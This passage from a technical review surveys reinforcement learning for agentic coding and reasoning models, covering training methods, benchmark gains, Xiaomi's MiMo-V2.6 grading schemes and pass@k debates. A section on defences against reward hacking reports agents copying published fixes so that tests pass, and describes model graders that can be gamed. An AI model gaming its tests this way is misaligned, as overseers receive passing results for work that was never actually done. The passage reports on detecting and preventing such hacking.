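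GSPO was designed to address a problem with mixture-of-experts models. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10% of the experts that the router picked for a given rollout changed after a single update. A token's probability can then jump because different experts process it, which makes the token ratios erratic. An earlier remedy recorded the experts used during generation and reused them in training. GSPO trained stably without this remedy and learned faster than GRPO, while clipping roughly a hundred times as many tokens.

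The clipping may matter more than the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a Qwen model of the same size on mathematics, once with a close variant of GSPO and once with the ratio removed from the update but the clipping kept. The two learning curves mostly overlapped.

In an agentic rollout, the model's own text alternates with the output of its commands. The model reads both, but the software masks the command output, leaving it out of the ratio and the update. Otherwise training would also push the model to predict what a terminal prints.

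Surge AI trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 on the attention and MLP matrices, leaving Kimi's trillion original weights unchanged. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter learns a d × 32 matrix B and a 32 × k matrix A, and the model uses W + BA. If W had 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter would have about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An adapter this small can be enough partly because the rewards carry so little information.

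Each round sampled eight rollouts for each of 16 tasks and split them between two updates. The run went through the tasks about once in 108 rounds, starting with the repository tasks. It produced roughly 13,800 rollouts, far fewer than R1-Zero's 5.3 million, but each was typically much longer. The agent's only tool was a command-line shell, and a rollout could fill a context of 262,144 tokens. The developers excluded rollouts that hit a length limit from the updates, and used neither SFT nor a KL penalty. Generation and training shared 64 H200 processors.

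### Results on six benchmarks

The benchmarks range from tasks much like the training data to far larger ones. SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs that affect several files. DeepSWE asks for new features, for which the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. The Terminal-Bench series sets hard command-line tasks, and SWE-Marathon asks for complete systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had changed nothing:

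| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before → after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 → 64.8 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 → 43.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 → 82.0 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 → 12.1 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 → 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 → 25.0 | 0.089 |

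All six scores rose, but most of the benchmarks are small, and the trained model attempted each task only once. On SWE-Marathon, the number of tasks solved rose from one to five. On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's attempts failed for technical reasons and were not scored; counting them as failures lowers its score to 10.8%. Three gains are significant at the usual 5% level, but none would remain significant after a simple correction for testing six benchmarks, which requires p below about 0.008.

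Pooling the results gives much stronger evidence. Mehta and colleagues counted Terminal-Bench 3 and Terminal-Bench 4 as one, because the second is a revision of the first. Across the resulting five sets of tasks, the estimated common gain is 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 11, p = 0.0007). DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon all came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, and the pooled p-value for these three is 0.004. Chance or leaked test problems are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

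The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from public leaderboards. Surge AI's own run of the starting model on DeepSWE scored 26.5%, compared with the public 31.0% for the same model and harness, which shows how far two measurements of one model can differ. Using the 26.5% figure would have made the gain look larger, with a p of 0.008. Surge AI has no run of its own to compare for Terminal-Bench 2.1, but a second outside evaluator got 67.0%, close to the 67.4% in the table. Leaving out both benchmarks weakens the pooled result to a p of 0.02.

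The evidence that the gains carry over to a new harness is weaker. Training used a loop modelled on mini-swe-agent, so only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon tested the model in an unfamiliar harness. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison relies on a public baseline, and SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks can produce large gains. It limited its ability to pick flattering results by choosing in advance which checkpoint to test, tuning no settings on the benchmarks and reporting every benchmark it ran. But it did not repeat the training with 1,700 cheaper, synthetic tasks, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the experts' work.

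### How the trained agent works differently

The trained model also took fewer steps than the starting model. Across both successful and failed attempts, the median fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

The starting model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. Of 83 failed attempts, 59% passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 84% left all existing behaviour intact. Mehta and colleagues read both models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved, and sorted the failures into lost requirements, narrow testing, silent regressions and weak ground truth.

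A missed requirement can be very small. On one task with 20 requirements, the starting model built nearly everything but defined two functions separately instead of attaching them to the object named in the specification. This mistake caused 16 of the 137 tests to fail. The trained model passed all 137.

Narrow testing means checking only the cases the code already handles. In one task, both named and unnamed functions had to accept default values. The starting model's code worked only for unnamed functions, and all the tests it wrote used unnamed functions. The trained model took its first test from the specification's example of a named function, then tried other forms.

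A silent regression occurs when a new feature works but something else is lost. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the starting model succeeded partly by deleting two components it should have kept. The trained model noted what had to remain before it began editing.

A check has weak ground truth when it repeats a mistake in the work it is checking. For example, the starting model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data it had generated under the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and tested its solver on the pair. This test exposed an instability in the solver.

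Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge about programming. The examples fit this conclusion, but they come only from tasks where the trained model did better, so they couldn't have shown it getting worse. Mehta and colleagues also don't report how often each failure occurred before and after training.

Two other findings are consistent with this. Surge AI reports that training a model on office work, with no coding tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 5.8 points. Yao and colleagues looked for features of terminal agents' rollouts that predict success. Ranking rollouts by habits that span several turns, such as checking results before stopping, placed a successful rollout above a failed one 74% of the time. Ranking them by individual skills, such as using a particular tool, did so about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.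 This is a correlation, though, and agents may find it easier to keep good habits on tasks they would solve anyway.

### Patch similarity and all-or-nothing tests

Earlier training on repositories used cruder rewards. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, ran no code during training. It gave −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch resembled the one that the project's developers had accepted. This needs no working copy of each project, so the public history of GitHub can supply an enormous number of tasks. The graded score also mattered, because when Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

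Given the right files, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fixed 5.4% of issues in one attempt before training with the method and 34.8% after. Much of the gain came from learning the answer format, which the starting model got right only 12.2% of the time. With SFT, which also taught the format, the model fixed 29.6%.

Similarity to the accepted patch is a poor measure of whether code is correct. Suppose the accepted repair for the faulty list function starts from the list's first element, numbers[0]. A patch that starts from numbers[1] differs by one character but crashes on a list with a single element. Replacing the whole body with Python's built-in max function is correct but shares little text with the accepted patch. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage correct alternatives like this one.

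Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes DeepSWE-Preview, an agent trained on test results instead. The agent, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, started from Qwen3-32B and trained on 4,500 repository tasks for six days on 64 H100 processors. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repository issues, rose from 23% to 42%. Training on two other collections of tasks brought little improvement, and often no rollout in a group solved the task, the problem that partial credit addresses.

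Even so, Together AI saw DeepSWE-Preview start to think through edge cases and run the project's existing tests before submitting. Mehta and colleagues attribute much the same habits in their own model to its training tasks and reward. Partial credit is probably not essential for learning these habits, since DeepSWE-Preview learned them from a reward of 0 or 1. Both runs did, however, penalise regressions.

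### Progress rewards for long terminal tasks

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) trained a terminal agent with a reward of P/20, where P is the number of checks passed. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, so tasks with more checks, which are assumed to be harder, can earn more. Dividing by 20 instead of by the task's own number of checks would make no difference in Surge AI's run, because all eight rollouts face the same checks and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. T1 samples only one rollout per task and compares its reward with a critic's prediction, so the scale of the reward affects training.

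A first run with a pass-or-fail reward peaked at 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the 49.4% from SFT alone. A later run with the new reward started from the SFT model and reached 64.0%. That run also used different tasks and a critic trained in advance, and Yang and colleagues say their results don't isolate the effect of the reward. Unlike Kimi, their agent became slower, averaging 94 turns per test task, up from 32 for the SFT model.

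Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, score progress during the rollout as well as at its end. They generate each task backwards from a hidden, complete solution, so the software knows the correct result of every stage. After each turn it computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1, a weighted sum over the stages. No stage can score higher than the stages it depends on, so a perfect summary of half-cleaned data gets at most half credit. The total reward is

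$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{task passed}]+0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where s_T is the state of the files at the end. A finished task earns 1.25 and an unfinished one at most 0.25, a much wider gap than in Surge AI's reward, where 11 of 12 checks earn 0.92. Each turn gets credit only for progress made from that turn onwards, so a late mistake doesn't cancel the credit for early work in the way a single final score does.

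Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on the same tasks with progress rewards and with a pass-or-fail reward. On a benchmark of computing and mathematics tasks, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.29 with progress rewards and stayed at 0.25 with the pass-or-fail reward. Progress rewards also cut the computing time per training step by almost half. The share of tasks solved completely in one attempt rose only from 6% to 7%. The method would be difficult to apply to Surge AI's repository tasks, because a real project has tests for the finished change but no record of what a correct half-finished change looks like.

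## One run on many kinds of agentic task: MiMo-V2.6

Surge AI used 64 processors to train one model on 1,700 programming tasks. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, used thousands of processors to train on programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together. Its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two such runs, each on a different mixture-of-experts model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, while MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Before these runs, both models had trained on many examples of agents at work and gone through a short SFT stage.

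Xiaomi livestreamed the runs, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026), and released the models in September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Pro was, at release, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index.

### The mixture of tasks

Code made up 68% of the tasks, aesthetic design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and context following 3%. Mathematics was not a separate category. The tasks most like R1-Zero's single-turn problems were in competition programming, which Xiaomi counts as code. Mathematics still entered training through the pretraining text, which included scientific and technical material.

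| Domain | What the agent does | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Repairs or extends a software project, or solves a contest problem | Tests, with a grader model comparing solutions to project tasks |
| General | Does office work with documents and simulated software | Yes-or-no criteria, checked by programs or a language model |
| Visual | Designs websites, games or slides, or copies a given design | A model's judgement of new designs; mainly visual similarity for copies |
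| Cybersecurity | Reproduces a known bug in a real program | Whether the crash has the right type and location |

The cybersecurity check has to be specific because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways, and most of those crashes are unrelated to the bug in question. Xiaomi decided against using a language model to grade these tasks because its grade for the same submission could change between runs.

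For the coding tasks, Xiaomi looked for faulty tests before training. An agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent compared the solutions with the written request. A passing solution that looked wrong suggested that the tests were too weak, and a failing solution that looked right suggested that they were too strict. Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times on the same code to find unreliable ones.

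### What the runs cost

Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or 25,088 rollouts in total. These contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, about 110,000 to 150,000 per rollout. Xiaomi's timeline of its two runs covers 30 steps, which would come to about 750,000 rollouts per model. R1-Zero used only 512 rollouts per step but trained for 10,400 steps.

Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. For Pro, 43.8% of the cost went on generating rollouts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading, so grading cost about $330,000.

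### Fast and slow tasks in one batch

Xiaomi found that average rollout time varied 66-fold across 25 task sources. To avoid waiting for the slowest tasks, it trained asynchronously, continuing to generate rollouts during updates and allowing them to lag the current policy by up to four updates.

It also used partial rollouts. Once enough groups have finished to fill a batch, the software pauses the unfinished rollouts, updates the weights, and has the new policy continue where the old one stopped. This avoids throwing away long rollouts, but the new policy must first reprocess the unfinished ones because the stored intermediate results came from the old weights.

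One rollout can therefore contain text from several policies. To correct for this, the software records each token's probability when the model samples it. It then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}\,M_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here ρ is the usual probability ratio, with the recorded value as its denominator, and the software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. M is 1 if ρ lies between two limits and 0 otherwise. The limits start at 0.2 and 5, so a token drops out of the update if its probability has changed more than fivefold. These limits are much looser than GRPO's usual 0.8 and 1.2. Xiaomi adjusted them during the run, separately for positive and negative advantages, to keep the policy's choices from becoming too predictable or too random.

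Asynchronous training creates another problem. If each batch took whichever groups finished first, quick tasks would crowd out slow ones. A component called the Sample Mixer prevents this by controlling how many rollouts of each kind are running. Suppose source i should supply B_i groups per batch, and a fraction r_i of its groups remain after the software discards those in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. The software must then generate B_i/r_i groups. If a rollout takes time t_i, the number of groups running at once should be proportional to

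$$t_i\,\frac{B_i}{r_i}$$

For example, suppose two sources should each supply 100 usable groups. Rollouts from the first take 10 minutes, and half of its groups are usable. Rollouts from the second take 60 minutes, and a quarter of its groups are usable. The software needs to run 200 groups from the first and 400 from the second, so it must keep 12 groups from the second running for every one from the first.

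When the software chooses which task to start next, it gives equal weight to these long-run needs and to what the current batch still lacks. In Xiaomi's simulation, the mix of running tasks was less stable when the software considered only the current batch, and batches filled less evenly when it considered only the long-run needs.

### Comparing solutions that pass

Two solutions can pass the same tests and still differ in quality. Suppose the task is to repair the function that returns 0 for lists of negative numbers. One agent changes the starting value to the list's first element. Another keeps the 0, adds a special case for negative lists and rewrites two unrelated functions. If both pass, GRPO reinforces them equally. A reviewer who saw only the second patch might think the special case was necessary, but the one-line repair shows that it isn't.

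Xiaomi used two methods to turn such comparisons into training signals, each on its own set of coding tasks. Groupwise Reward Synthesis (GRS) was for some of the tasks that the model usually solved. Before training, an agent studies several attempts at a task and writes criteria for judging later ones. Some criteria concern the code, such as how it handles edge cases, and others concern the agent's behaviour, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. During training, a grader model inspects each rollout and scores it against these criteria. The reward is

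$$R_i=T_i\,Q_i\,H_i$$

where T_i is 1 if the rollout passes the tests and 0 otherwise, Q_i is the score for its code and H_i the score for its behaviour. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass and all get 0.9 for their code, but four get 0.9 for behaviour and four get 0.6. Their rewards are 0.81 and 0.54, and subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.135 and −0.135. With test results alone, the group would have taught the model nothing. Rollouts that fail the tests still get 0, however good their code looks.

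The remaining project tasks use Groupwise Advantage Redistribution (GAR), which makes the comparison during training. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The software keeps only groups with both passes and failures, and puts all the attempts in one workspace with the project and the test results. A grader agent then reads the patches and the parts of the rollouts that seem important, and can run further tests.

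The grader scores each passing solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The suitability of the approach counts for 30% of the total, precision for 25%, keeping changes to a minimum for 20%, avoiding side effects for 15% and consistency with the rest of the project for 10%. These scores sort the solutions into three tiers and provide a first ranking within each tier. The grader can revise that ranking if it gives evidence.

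Each solution's place determines a factor f. For Flash, the best solution in the top tier gets 1 and the others in that tier get 0.9. Middle-tier solutions get between 0.85 and 0.4 according to rank, and those in the bottom tier get 0.2. The new advantage of a passing solution is

$$A_i^\star=(1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where R̄ is the share of the group that passed and f̄ is the average factor among the passing solutions. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, two in the top tier and two in the middle:

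| Passing solution | Factor | Advantage from tests | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier, first | 1 | +0.5 | +0.635 |
| Top tier, second | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.571 |
| Middle tier, first | 0.85 | +0.5 | +0.540 |
| Middle tier, second | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.254 |

The four new advantages still add up to 2, and the four failures stay at −0.5 each. The last solution gets less than half the credit of the one above it, even though the two may be almost equally good. The formula uses rank, so two untied solutions in the middle tier always get values at opposite ends of its range.

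Keeping the total constant turned out to matter. If the software only multiplied the advantages by the factors, the positive ones in this example would add up to 1.575 and the negative ones to −2, so training would discourage failures more than it encouraged successes. Dong and colleagues tried this on Flash. Over 30 steps, the average rollout grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100, compared with growth from 46,500 to 69,900 with the full method. The policy's choices also became much more random. (In practice, Xiaomi limits the rescaling for Flash to a factor of 1.5, and when that limit applies, the advantages of the failures change too.)

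Dong and colleagues also compared GAR with plain test rewards, training Flash on code alone with 128 prompts per step. With test rewards, its score on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, as rollouts grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, and they stopped the run there. With GAR, the score was 62.2% at step 28 and peaked at 63.4% at step 44. Much of this large difference comes from the collapse of the test-reward run. A simple length penalty might have prevented some of that collapse with much less compute, but the paper doesn't test one as an alternative.

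In the mixed runs, Xiaomi also used a length penalty. On tasks that the policy solves often enough, a successful rollout loses some reward if it is much longer than the other successful ones. Another penalty applies to single turns, where the tokens of a malformed tool call get no credit if the rollout succeeds and an extra penalty if it fails. This is a modest form of step-level credit assignment that, unlike GiGPO, doesn't need states to recur.

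### The risks of a model as grader

GAR's grader is the version of Pro from just before reinforcement learning. It takes about 600 seconds per group, while Claude Opus 5, which Xiaomi used at first, took about 2,000. But this grader may share the policy's blind spots, and it doesn't improve during the run. By the end, a grader that scores 58.4% on DeepSWE is judging the work of a policy that scores over 70%. However, the grader is given the test results and failed attempts, which makes judging easier than solving the task.

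In GAR, a mistaken ranking changes how the passing solutions share their credit, but it can't make a failing solution count as a pass. If the grader's output is unusable, for instance because it leaves out a solution, the software uses the test-based advantages instead. A false accusation of cheating can do more damage, because the software sets the reward to 0 when the grader confirms that a solution came from a leaked answer. In the example above, a false accusation against one of the four passing solutions would change its advantage from +0.5 to −0.375.

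It is less clear whether the grader's preferences match those of human programmers. Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare solutions to 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which method produced them. Solutions from the GAR-trained policy averaged 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the policy trained on tests alone. However, Claude applied the same five criteria that the grader had used in training. The result shows that the policy learned to satisfy those criteria as judged by a second model, but it doesn't show that a project's maintainers would prefer its code.

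Scores for office work and open-ended design depend more on the judge, because a program can't test much of the work's quality. For office tasks, Xiaomi tried to make the criteria robust by comparing repeated judgements, using several judge models, and building solutions that looked right but didn't do the work. This helps against known tricks, but the model can still learn new ones during training.

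### Defences against reward hacking

DeepCoder's developers worried about programs that printed memorised answers. In Xiaomi's repository tasks, the usual problem was that the agent found the published fix for a bug and copied it, so the tests passed even though the agent hadn't worked out the repair.

To guard against cheating, Xiaomi first added examples to the training before reinforcement learning. In each one, the model noticed it had started to cheat, corrected its reasoning and went back to the task. Xiaomi also removed traces of the solutions from the environments and restricted network access. A separate agent then searched the environments for remaining ways to cheat. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more.

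Policies can still discover new hacks during training, so Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts and GAR's grader checked for copied solutions. Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both runs, though this excludes any hacks the checks missed. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, even a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacked rollouts per step.

### The frozen router and the failures

In each mixture-of-experts layer of Pro, a router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token. When Xiaomi let reinforcement learning change the router, the load across experts became very uneven. At the layer it examined, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 times the average to 16 times within 20 steps. The share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%.

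Xiaomi then restored the original router in the step-20 model and left the other weights unchanged. The load returned almost to its starting balance, and benchmark performance didn't change. This is good evidence that changes in the router had caused the imbalance and that the model's gains so far didn't depend on those changes. Xiaomi therefore froze the router, and the load stayed balanced while performance improved normally.

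Freezing the router did not prevent every imbalance. The software processes each batch in small pieces, and in one piece a group of processors received more than 30 times the average number of tokens at a single layer. These processors ran out of memory, although the load across the whole batch was fairly even.

*MiMo-V2.6*'s failure analysis covers interruptions like this one, not mistakes by the finished models. Faulty processor memory caused some, and a crash in the cluster that ran the cybersecurity tasks caused another. Pro's run had to restart after step 14 because the software could no longer reach the grader over the network. Partial rollouts also caused problems. After a restart, short rollouts finish first, so the software underestimated how long the others would be, started too many rollouts and filled the available memory. Late in Flash's run, the rollouts were long enough to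 exhaust the main memory of the machines that assembled the batches.

### What other developers do

Much of this set-up is common practice. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, also describes asynchronous training on several kinds of agentic task. A central program balances the tasks and discards rollouts that lag too far behind the policy. Like Xiaomi, Z.ai froze a component that makes selections, though in its case the component chooses which earlier tokens the attention reads. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with rollouts of up to a million tokens. Xiaomi is unusual in training on all its domains in one run. Z.ai trained first on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal parts, then on agentic tasks in a separate stage. According to a summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained separate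 policies for different domains and levels of effort, then combined them by distillation, in which one model learns to match several teachers' token probabilities. Xiaomi also added a distillation stage, but only after the mixed run. GAR's ranking of passing solutions is Xiaomi's own addition.

### Results

On a revised version of DeepSWE, with scores averaged over three attempts per task, Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning and Flash rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. After distillation, the released Pro scored 71.9% and the released Flash 67.9%. The previous generation's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had scored 19.0%, so about 39 of the 53 points gained between the two released Pro models came before the mixed run began.

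Both models also improved overall on AutomationBench, which tests work across several office applications, and on Xiaomi's own test of visual coding. They generally used more tokens as they improved, even though GAR may steer the policy towards shorter solutions.

The gains on DeepSWE carried over to new harnesses, whereas Surge AI had only weak evidence of such transfer. In one experiment, Xiaomi trained the model in four small harnesses and tested it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. Average pass@1 in the three new harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%.

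Further evidence comes from a 9-billion-weight Qwen model that Xiaomi first fine-tuned on MiMo's output and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each domain:

| Domain | Benchmark | Before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | SWE-Bench Pro | 44.6 → 47.6 |
| General | AutomationBench | 30.3 → 33.1 |
| General | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.1 → 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity | Xiaomi's own test | 31.3 → 47.0 |
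| Visual | Xiaomi's own test | 64.0 → 72.4 |

All 11 scores that Xiaomi reports for this model went up. The average gain was 10.2 points on the company's four in-house tests, which use the same kinds of task as the training, and 5.9 points on the seven public benchmarks.

These separate runs can't show whether mixing the domains helped. For a rough comparison, the code-only run with GAR brought Flash to 63.4% on DeepSWE with about 90,000 rollouts. The mixed run reached 65.7%, but its 30 steps would have included about 510,000 code rollouts if 68% of all its rollouts were code. The other domains didn't stop Flash from getting better at code, but it would take a code-only run of the same size to tell whether they sped up that improvement or slowed it down.

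## Pass@k tests of what training adds in single-turn and multi-turn tasks

A higher pass@1 after training can mean that a model solves new problems, or only that it more often solves problems it already solved occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving the starting model many more attempts.

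They compared starting and trained models on single-turn mathematics and programming problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models included the released Dr. GRPO and DAPO models and DeepCoder. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

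One run shows how this develops. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@256, training problems (%) | Pass@1, new problems (%) | Pass@256, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
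| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points. Most of that drop came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but barely on the new ones. The run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so overfitting may explain some of the drop. There was no crossover by k = 256 on the easier MATH-500, where models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the starting model's 96.2%.

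### The argument that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues inferred that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, which researchers call sharpening. The lists of solved problems support this inference. Given many attempts at AIME 2024, one trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its starting model solved all 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those. The starting model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though that check covered only two problems.

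Pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better at every k after fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. A plausible reason reinforcement learning would fare differently is that it can only reinforce what the policy samples, and text far from the model's pretrained habits is nearly always nonsense that gets no reward. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence from the model's internals, finding that training changed the final output probabilities but left the internal representations of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged.

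Lucky guesses are more likely at large values of k. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME questions that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. They found sound reasoning for five of six problems with the starting model and four of six with the trained one, though these samples are small. Lucky guesses affect the programming results less, because a guess seldom passes every test.

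### What a crossover can hide

As k grows, the starting model can overtake the trained one even if the trained model can still find every solution. Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%, because the trained model now solves B so rarely that 256 attempts usually miss it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets crossovers as a shift of probability between problems rather than a ceiling on what training can reach.

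An average can also hide problems that moved in the opposite direction. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training. More problems went from solvable to unsolved, so the average fell. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may then appear newly solvable in the next test. But when the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

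Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues' own GRPO run lasted 450 steps, and one of the programming models they tested had trained for 832, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. In *ProRL* (2025), the best-known study of longer training, the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. It suggests that early training exploits what already works and may narrow the range of solvable problems, while longer training explores and can widen it. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the starting model at large k.

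Training before reinforcement learning may also affect the result. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a 1-billion-weight model trained on school word problems with and without SFT first. After SFT on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. The proposed explanation is that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, leaving little to discover. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs also skipped SFT and still lowered pass@k at large k. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal such a drop.

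### Selecting old strategies and building new ones

Pass@k counts correct answers but doesn't measure how the model found them. Two studies from 2026 examined the models' methods in artificial tasks where the experimenters controlled what the models had learned beforehand, and reached opposite conclusions.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, adding 3 to an unknown number and multiplying by 4 gives 8. The model can work backwards, dividing 8 by 4 to get 2 and then subtracting 3 to get −1, which is 10 modulo 11. It can also work forwards, carrying the unknown through each step and solving 4x + 12 = 8 at the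 end, which takes more work.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems of two to five steps. All three copies solved about 80% of these problems. GRPO then trained them on problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model passed 95%. It had learned which method suited which problem. GRPO also made the model more accurate at carrying out a method it already knew, but only if the new problems were harder than those used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers saw no new method appear.

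Abdulsalam and colleagues did see new methods in a task that favoured shortcuts. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and the rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the reward depended only on that letter and the output format. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to apply one rule at a time on the harder problems.

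The model began to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a", which it had not seen in pretraining. Merged steps started to become more common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, whereas the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. A comparison model, fine-tuned on its own successful rollouts, also tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. That method trains the model to copy everything in a successful rollout, including bad steps. GRPO also makes a step less likely if it occurs more often in the failures than in the successes of the same group.

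The result also held in a pretrained model. Qwen3-4B first learned from examples to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, and was then trained with GRPO under a tight length limit. On four levels of circuits too long for the one-gate method, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts, while its starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in seven of nine test circuits, a shortcut that the training data neither demonstrated nor required.

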